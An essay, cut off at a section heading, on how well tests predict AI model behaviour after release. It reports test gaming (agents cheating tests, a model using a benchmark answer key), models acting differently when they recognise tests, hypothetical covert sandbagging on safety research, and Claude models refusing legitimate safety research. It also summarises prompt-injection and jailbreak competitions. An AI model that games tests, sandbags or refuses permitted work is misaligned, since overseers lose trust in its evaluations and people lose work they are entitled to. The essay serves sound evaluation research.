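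Language models can write the test scenarios for chatbots and software agents. In Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, one model sets up a scenario and plays the user, while another grades the tested model's behaviour. Petri starts from short descriptions of situations to explore, and Bloom from a description of one behaviour to measure. These tools make scenarios easy to produce, but a large number of scenarios doesn't guarantee broad coverage. A thousand scenarios from one description may share a language, a tone and a kind of user, because the model that wrote them tends to repeat the same choices. An evaluator could reduce this problem by taking each scenario's attributes from a covering array and leaving only the wording to the model.

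### The list that someone wrote

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure coverage only against a list of factors and values that someone wrote down. Suppose an evaluator covers all 3,040 value pairs of her 20 attributes, with every prompt in English. Her pairwise coverage is 100%, even though her list omits language. Olmo, which failed only on translated requests, could pass her test.

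If she then adds language as a 21st attribute with four values, the total rises to 3,360 pairs, and her old tests cover 3,120 of them, or 93%. Yet three quarters of the full combinations are now in languages she has never tried. Pair coverage can therefore be high even when a whole category is missing, so she should first check that every value appears in her tests.

Defenders of the method can reply that an explicit list of factors can at least be inspected. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of combinations that a set of tests leaves out, to help estimate the remaining risk. This measurement is possible only if the factors are written down. A reviewer may not notice that a loose collection of prompts is entirely in English, but she would see at once that a table has no column for language. She can also ask specialists or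 another model what else is missing, though nobody will think of some failures until they happen.

Colbourn's 28-test array has room for 24 four-valued attributes, so the evaluator could add language and three other attributes to her list without increasing the number of tests. She would still need graders who can judge answers in the new languages.

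## What adversarial search finds that random sampling misses

Adversarial search needs less foresight than a covering array, which includes only the conditions that someone thought to list. It starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it step by step, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to failing. It can find inputs that make the model fail and that a random test would practically never include, often very close to ordinary inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

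The argument that such failures follow from high-dimensional geometry goes back to an experiment by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. A network was trained to classify random points by which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task is trivial for a program that measures the distance from the centre, but it is useful for an experiment because the right answer is never in doubt. The points are also spread evenly over the two surfaces, so the data distribution is known exactly.

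Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new random points from each sphere. It made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and taking up to 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error score. After every step, they moved the point back onto its sphere, so the search stayed on the surface that the data came from. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

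Random sampling misses these errors because they lie in specific directions. A random step of length 0.18 spreads over all 500 dimensions and moves only about 0.008 along any one of them, whereas the search puts the whole step in a direction that leads to an error. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors in the fully trained networks, but it may have been too weak to find any.

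### How wrong coefficients give right answers

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose errors they could work out exactly. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. The squared coordinates of a point add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. The network is therefore perfect if every coefficient α is between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. If even one coefficient is outside that range, errors exist.

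After the network was trained on a million examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. Yet it made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^-20, or one error in about 270 million years at a billion inputs a day. A figure in the same paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10^-11 for a network trained on the same number of examples. Both rates are too low to measure by sampling.

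The network can classify random points correctly even when its coefficients are wrong, because the errors cancel. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5, which is too low, and half are 1.1, which is too high. A random point has its length spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so the total on the inner sphere is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network gives the right answer. But a point on the inner sphere exactly along an axis with a coefficient of 1.1 gives a total of 1.1, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. Random points almost never lie that close to an axis.

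Training doesn't reliably remove such errors, because it rewards average performance. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with 500 correct coefficients and continued training, its average score improved but its worst case got much worse, and errors had appeared after 1,000 steps. But a network of this kind did learn 500 correct coefficients when it was trained on unlimited fresh examples, so errors are not inevitable on this task.

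### How far away an error can be

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far any network's errors can be from typical points. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. An isoperimetric theorem shows that, among all error regions of that size, a single round cap is the farthest from a typical point.

On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11 degrees from the pole, far from most places. In 500 dimensions it extends 84 degrees, almost to the equator. The reason is that the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, and it approximately follows a bell curve with that spread. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. Most points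 are near the equator, and therefore about 0.10 from an error. In general,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions, p is the accuracy on the sphere, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The table applies this to 500 dimensions, where two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

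| Error rate | Random trials for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Limit on the average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.27 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 | 0.41 |

Reducing the error rate by 18 orders of magnitude makes the errors practically impossible to find by sampling, but moves them at most four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs and found that, wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were nearly as far away as the formula allows. Bad design therefore doesn't explain the nearby errors on this task, and the only way to move them much farther away is to make them much rarer.

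### Rare, close and inside the distribution

These errors don't fit the idea that models are safe when they interpolate and fail when they extrapolate. The misclassified points lie on the same surface as the training data, and the data distribution is as dense there as anywhere else. If extrapolation means falling outside the convex hull of the training data, practically every new point in this experiment is an extrapolation, and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

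Distance from the training data doesn't identify the errors either. With 50 million training points, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 away from its nearest training example. An error 0.18 away from that new point can be at most 0.18 farther from the training data, and may be closer. So a failure can be extremely rare even though it is within the distribution and close to ordinary inputs.

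The random test measured the error rate accurately, but a low rate doesn't show how hard the errors are to find deliberately.

### Photographs are not spheres

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for the same connection in image classifiers. They started with errors that random testing can find, by adding random noise to pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each moves it a total distance of about 5.54. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the nearest error is only about 0.23 (2.33 × 0.1) from the clean picture, 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

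Most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures that Ford and colleagues tested had errors at about the distance predicted for a flat boundary, even though real boundaries are not flat. For a boundary of any shape, if the error rate in this noise is 1%, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error.

Evaluators can easily measure errors in noise by random sampling, and a defence that doesn't reduce them may not stop adversarial examples either. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences against adversarial examples, which other researchers had already broken, also brought no improvement in noise. This warning sign isn't infallible, since one MNIST network resisted small alterations better than usual without doing better in noise.

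Other evidence suggests that the sphere theorem explains only part of what happens with real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow errors about five times as far away, so the network's own boundary must explain why they are closer.

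Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of dimension in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank three collections of pictures to four sizes each, between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, some with defences. For each collection and size, they took the most robust network and measured the alteration needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The mean squared change per pixel fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest pictures to the largest.

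Whether the errors became closer depends on how distance is measured. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels, so the total distance the search had to move a picture grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. But the distances between the pictures themselves grew about sixfold, so the errors became closer relative to those distances.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether real images meet the assumptions of later theorems of this kind, which require each class to be spread fairly evenly through the space. They found that the images do not, because each class occupied a share of the space that shrank at least exponentially as the dimension rose. With the measured values, one prominent theorem's lower bound on the probability was negative, so it guaranteed nothing. It is still unknown whether the trend comes from geometry or from the way neural networks are built.

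### What carries over to text

Language is even less like a sphere. Because text is discrete, the number of prompts near a given one is finite, though it can be huge. *InfoBERT* (2020) uses the fact that if each of n words has at most k possible replacements, there are at most k^n variants. A 20-word prompt with five options for each word has about 95 trillion variants.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves a version of the geometric argument for discrete data, where the distance between two sequences is the number of positions at which they differ. An efficient algorithm can start from a typical sequence of length n and reach any sufficiently large set of errors by changing a number of positions that grows more slowly than n. In the standard cases, this number grows like √n, which is about 32 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, up to a constant factor.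 But the proof assumes that the positions are independent of each other, and the words in a sentence aren't.

Researchers also don't agree on what "close" means for text. Some count replaced words, while *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. By that measure, a question about how to kill a process on a computer is two edits away from one about killing a princess, while a faithful Thai translation of the first question is about as far from it as a text can be. A theorem about small changes in spelling would therefore have little bearing on requests that mean the same thing.

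The geometric results therefore show that a clean random test, even with millions of trials, can't rule out that every harmless-looking prompt has a failure nearby, though they don't prove that every such prompt does. Something similar seems to happen in language models, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators need to have people try to cause such failures to find out how easily people can reach them.

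### Results of large red-teaming exercises

The security company Gray Swan has run two large public competitions in which participants tried to make AI agents break rules or harm their users. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which covered only attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. In most of that competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

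| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. In 2026, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 harmful goals included in the results, participants achieved all 37 against Gemini but only 13 against Claude.

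These percentages aren't comparable to failure rates from random tests, because the attempts weren't a random sample and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Participants also saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single exchange, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

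Successful attacks in 2026 rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have levelled off. But reuse may explain part of the steady rise, because the organisers removed only exact copies and counted an old attack with a few words changed as a new success.

Failures that a search finds in one model can serve as tests for others, though less well when the first model is much weaker. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore find no failures and still learn very little about its safety.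 *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly concludes that security tests have to keep adapting as real attackers do.

The effort needed to break a model is often more informative than whether someone managed it. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But for requests about biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. It also reports that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation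 in resistance, so a developer can't count on a more capable model being harder to break.

More recent results show further progress, but also large differences between models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best score so far on a Gray Swan test of resistance to attacks on agents. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This suggests that the first two models can resist attackers with similar skills and budgets, but it doesn't prove that they have no failures. How much the result should reassure us depends on how often the same search succeeds against models known to be unsafe.

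### Whether anyone will search

Random testing is a better guide than adversarial search to accidental harm in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't take 1,000 calculated steps towards the worst possible answer. If inputs arrive at random and the failure rate is 10^-20, the failure will almost certainly never happen, and effort spent on removing it would be better spent elsewhere.

Random sampling fails for attackers, who choose inputs because they cause failures. An attacker needs to find a weakness only once, and can then reuse it or share it with unskilled people. Users' protection therefore depends on how hard it is to find a failing input, not on how often such inputs appear in ordinary traffic.

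Attackers can also keep trying. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, so extra attempts can help less than a calculation assuming independence would predict. VentureBeat reports figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one setting, where the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, 20 would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding setting, all 200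 attempts failed. The benefit of repeated attempts evidently depends on the setting, so an evaluator should report success at several numbers of attempts, separately for each setting.

An agent's persistence can also have the same effect as an adversarial search, even when nobody intends an attack. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests may try one solution after another until something passes. If the tests wrongly accept one bad solution in 10,000, a single bad solution will almost never pass, but an agent that tries 1,000 different ones has about a 10% chance of getting one accepted, and a better chance if it learns from each rejection.

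Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, another model from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. An evaluator who samples user requests would see nothing unusual, because the requests are ordinary and the search happens within the agent's work.

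## How a model can pass its tests and act differently elsewhere

A model can pass any number of tests and still behave differently after release if its behaviour depends on a feature that every test input has and inputs in real use lack. This is true whether the test inputs are chosen by random sampling, covering arrays or adversarial search.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying logical problem in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman defined the word "grue" to describe an object that is either green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. But if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before t are blue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two generalisations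 contradict each other about emeralds not examined before t.

Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on the language it is written in, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. Imagined speakers of another language might have "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. Bleen things are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. These speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a date. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats the riddle as a problem of choosing between scientific models. Many statements fit the data, and we need a reason to extend one of them, rather than another, to new cases.

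### "Saferous" models

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the riddle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout a model's training but stops holding after release. The paper defines "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the same training could produce a safe model or a saferous one. A test can't distinguish the two if E holds throughout it. Olmo is a mild real example, where E is "the request is in English". It answered harmful requests in other languages after a clean result in English.

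We can prove this by counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and we have observed it on m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with our observations. Each possible output at an unobserved input occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so the observations don't favour any output there.

Ebtekar and colleagues use an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. We have seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, as most people would guess, and just as many send 0 to 9.

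More tests under E cannot distinguish a safe model from a saferous one, because the two behave identically while E holds. Kaur's likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a clean result under these two hypotheses, is therefore exactly 1 whether we run 3,000 trials or 3 billion. A clean result may still be strong evidence against a model that fails everywhere.

This is consistent with the guarantee from random sampling, which requires test inputs drawn from the deployment distribution. In such a sample, inputs fall outside E about as often as in real use. If 1% of inputs fall outside E, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But testers can't easily escape some conditions, such as "nobody has released this model yet", and they may never think of others.

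An evaluator therefore needs a different kind of evidence to tell a safe model from a saferous one. She can vary E, if she can guess what it is. She can look inside the model for signs that its behaviour depends on E. Or she can argue that training is much more likely to produce the safe model, perhaps because neural networks tend to learn simple rules.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers encountered a form of this problem before anyone worried about chatbots recognising tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and the usual test can't show which one the developer has.

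In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting values. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on photographs with heavy artificial corruption.

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation among the 50 copies (points) |
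|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by half a point on ordinary images but by about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used the standard test to pick the copies that handle corrupted images better.

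Copies of a model can pass the same tests and act differently elsewhere when the training data don't determine what they learn. Something as arbitrary as the random seed can then decide it, so distribution shift alone doesn't explain the difference. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this underspecification with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect every copy of that classifier to learn the same defect.

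The researchers found a similar spread in ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The smaller number of pictures from that camera did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). A hospital using that type of camera could get a better or worse system depending on the random seed used in training.

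This objection applies to some arguments for releasing AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has run earlier versions of a language model safely for over a year. The new version does at least as well on the developer's safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The 50 image classifiers were far more alike than two versions of a language model usually are, yet they behaved differently outside the standard test.

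### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The corrupted photographs mostly made the classifiers incompetent. More worryingly, a model might keep its abilities outside the training distribution but use them for something its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and demonstrates it with a simple video game.

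In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the player can't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

The trained agent was good at this. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so testing the agent on more levels of that kind, even millions of them, could not have shown which goal it had learned. In Ord's terms, an agent that sees a coin elsewhere has to hyperpolate, because the coin's position relative to the wall never varied in training.

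Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was just moving right or heading for the end wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. This evidence from inside the system correctly showed that the coin didn't matter, but it would have led to a wrong prediction of where the agent would go.

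Varying E worked well here. When the coin was placed randomly on just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with the coin placed within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that pursued the coin after it continued learning on the changed levels without any reward information.

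But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large. In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to vary because they had built the misleading pattern themselves.

### When the condition is "this looks like a test"

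The most discussed condition for language models is that an input looks like a test. A model's behaviour can depend on this only if something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported evidence that models can make this distinction. One method was to give a model the record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test.

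They also sorted the models' stated reasons into types. These included the test's format, such as multiple-choice options, artificial details, such as a made-up website, recall of a published benchmark, and signs in the context that someone was assessing the model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used the same types to study small models in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*. Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but about 60% for models with around 12 billion.

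When Singh and Chaudhary edited prompts to remove the signs of a test, the edits changed the classification of 56% of prompts for Gemma 3 4B and 40.5% for Gemma 3 12B. This suggests that making prompts look more natural will work less well on larger models. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

The records that Needham and colleagues used were also fixed, so a model might have to judge another model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) generates new test interactions with each model it examines, so the interactions reflect that model's own behaviour.

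Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to find out which parts of a safety test let a model recognise it as a test. They had GPT-5 and three Claude models act as research assistants inside an AI company, and found no sabotage of safety research. An automated grader flagged a few attempts, but the ones that people checked were all false alarms.

A model could recognise such a test by its task or by its environment, which includes the simulated user and the results from software tools. To separate the two, the researchers took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, and gave the same tasks to models in the simulated environment. They showed models a real record next to a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated record came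 from a sabotage test, the models could identify it, and they often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and the remaining cues came mainly from the task, so better simulation won't remove them. Souly and colleagues point out that a model can reasonably suspect a test when it receives a high-stakes job that such models rarely do in practice. If models do receive such jobs after release, they should be just as suspicious then, and the test would still be representative in that respect.

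Models also mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. These figures average over every version of each conversation. The model running the test could go back and try again when the tested model became suspicious, so counting only the final versions would understate how often models suspected a test.

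### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that says it may be in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised this possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. A model can also internally represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a representation in six openly available models. They compared each model's activations after statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference as a direction for measuring other prompts. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least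 93.9% of each model's answers to one of the benchmarks showed no sign that the model recognised a test. Benchmark questions and users' messages also differ in subject and style, which may explain part of the separation.

Even the internal signal and the model's stated suspicion of being tested were only weakly correlated, at below 0.19 in every model and layer. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it mention being tested more often, but Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether it made the model behave better or worse.

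To find out whether recognition matters, an evaluator has to compare behaviour. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for this:

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour on a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D is its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble real use. The grader must apply the same standard in both. The definition requires no view about what the model recognises or intends.

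In one worked example, a model schemes (here, misbehaves covertly) in 5% of test trials, and the developer wants to claim that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in use than in the test, it is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test appears to support it. A finding that a model *can* do something would still hold, because one observed case is enough to establish it.

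An average score across test-like and realistic contexts can't show whether a model behaves differently in the two. Suppose one model always misbehaves in test-like contexts and never in realistic ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the trials come from each kind of context, both models score 50%. Evaluators therefore have to report the two rates separately.

About 50 trials in each context would usually be enough to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 25%. Detecting a difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 10,000 trials in each. Constructing the realistic context is often harder than running enough trials. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that if a task exists only as a test, the difference in behaviour between the two contexts is undetermined, and evaluators should treat claims about behaviour in use as weakened.

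Experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, described by Vishwarupe and colleagues, provide the most direct evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI had trained models not to scheme, which made them misbehave covertly less often in tests but also made them more aware of their situation. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test.

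This doesn't measure the rate after release, because a test in which researchers suppress one kind of reasoning still differs from ordinary use in many other ways. The suppression can also have side effects. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, for example, one model returned empty answers at some settings. The result does show that we can't assume the low rate in the standard test holds elsewhere.

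When a model recognises a test, its measured ability can also be distorted. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that some difficult research questions came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions therefore did not measure how well it could research an ordinary user's question.

A model doesn't necessarily behave better when it recognises a test. It might misbehave because it has inferred that researchers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features related to sycophancy in an open OpenAI model raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. This doesn't establish a model's motive in any particular test, but it is a reason to measure whether models behave better or worse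 when they recognise one.

### Training and tasks that change the context

Training can improve a model's behaviour mainly in the situations that developers test. Suppose a developer finds misconduct in a test and trains the model directly on similar cases. The model's score on that test will probably improve, but the developer would need to test it in quite different situations to find out whether its behaviour has improved there too. If those results stayed the same, the training would have mainly taught the model how to act in one kind of case.

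Training examples that look less like the test could conceivably have a broader effect. If they did, a developer who chose between the two methods only by which had examples more like the test would choose the worse one.

A model's behaviour may also depend on a condition unrelated to testing. For example, a model might do worse work on a coding task when told it is safety research than when told the same task is research to improve AI capabilities, and not admit to the difference.

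An ordinary coding test would not reveal this, because the model can do the work and does it properly under the other description. A monitor for forbidden actions could also miss it, since poor work is not one of them. Evaluators would have to give the model matched tasks under both descriptions and repeat the comparison for each new version.

Some real models do behave differently depending on the purpose of the work. Two of the Claude models that Souly and colleagues tested often refused to help with safety research, for example when it aimed to reduce a model's autonomy. They refused openly, so the testers could see and count the refusals. But covert underperformance looks like a lack of ability unless testers also give the model the same task described differently.

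### Which rules training favours

The counting argument treats every rule that fits the data as equally likely, but critics can reasonably reply that training strongly favours some rules. Otherwise, networks would do no better than chance on photographs they hadn't seen. The worst rule that fits the data is therefore not necessarily a likely one. Training on insecure code gives an example of one rule being favoured over another, since the models learned to misbehave broadly even though "malicious only when writing code" also fitted the training examples.

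Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any successful learner needs such a preference, and they describe evidence that neural networks favour simple rules. One mathematical result is that in wide networks, which have many units in each layer, a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried settings at random until one fitted the training data would therefore be more likely to find a simple function. Researchers do not yet know whether this extends to every rule with a short description, or to the way developers train large models.

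*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns the reply into a bound on risk for one proposed design, a system trained only to predict. It groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. If at most a fraction R of any group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous members of a group at most C times more common, then the chance of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that R and C are small is difficult. The paper argues that they are, based on the predictor's design, but the argument doesn't automatically carry over to chatbots trained to act.

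A preference for simplicity makes some dangerous rules implausible. A model is unlikely to behave well until a particular date and badly afterwards, unless someone trained it to do so. But the simplest rule that fits isn't always the intended one. The CoinRun agent may have learned "go right" because it was probably easier to learn than "find the coin". In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the preference was also too weak to make 50 copies of one network behave alike.

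How simple a rule is also depends on what the model has already learned, just as "grue" can be a basic word in one language and need a complicated definition in another. Heidari and colleagues could tell tests from real use by the activations of two Olmo models that had not yet been trained as assistants. A model with such a signal needs to learn little more to behave differently in tests, but for a rule based on an arbitrary date, it would have to learn the date from scratch.

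If a model can tell tests from real use, whether it learns to act on the difference would depend on its training. If graders penalise misconduct only in settings that look like tests, a model that behaves well only in those settings scores as highly as one that behaves well everywhere. It scores lower if graders also penalise misconduct in settings that the model can't distinguish from real use.

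## How well tests predict behaviour after release

The direct way to find out how good a test is is to record its predictions, release the model and count the failures in real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with deployment simulation, their method of replaying real conversations. The method addresses several of the problems described so far, because the inputs are a random sample of real use, nobody has to list situations in advance, and little about the conversations suggests that they are a test.

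A program picks a user's message at random from recent traffic and cuts the conversation off after that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions grades each reply for the familiar kinds. The share of replies in each category is the forecast. After release, the same grader grades replies from real traffic.

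The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the results describe ordinary chat.

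### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

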